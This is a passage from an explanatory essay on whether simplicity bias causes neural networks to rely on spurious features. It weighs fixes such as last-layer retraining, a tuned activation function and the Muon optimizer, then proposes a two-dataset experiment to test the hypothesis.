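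Some fixes also depend on the researcher choosing in advance which feature the network should use. Last-layer retraining uses data in which the researcher has separated the core feature from the spurious one, and Teney and colleagues tuned their activation function on images where only the photograph was informative. This is acceptable if the goal is a better classifier, but it is a weaker test of whether simplicity bias causes the reliance, because the procedure would have searched for any property of the network that favoured the chosen feature.

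Fazla and Hashemi's method uses neither group labels nor balanced validation data. Its success is evidence that networks learn the spurious features in these benchmarks early, but this could be because the features are large or strongly correlated with the label, rather than because they are simple.

A failed fix would not refute the hypothesis either, because it may have removed only one of the network's preferences. Muon removed a preference for strong features and increased reliance on the faint pixel, but a network trained with it might still prefer features that take little computation.

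An experiment could separate these explanations by weakening the bias on two datasets. The spurious feature would be simpler than the core feature in the first dataset and more complex in the second. All the features would have the same scale, and the two features in each dataset would be equally predictive in training. If simplicity bias drives reliance, weakening it should reduce reliance on the spurious feature in the first dataset and increase it in the second. There is no reason to expect that reversal from a method that simply trains networks better. The Muon study found such a reversal for brightness, and the slab and parity features described earlier could be used to run the same test for complexity.
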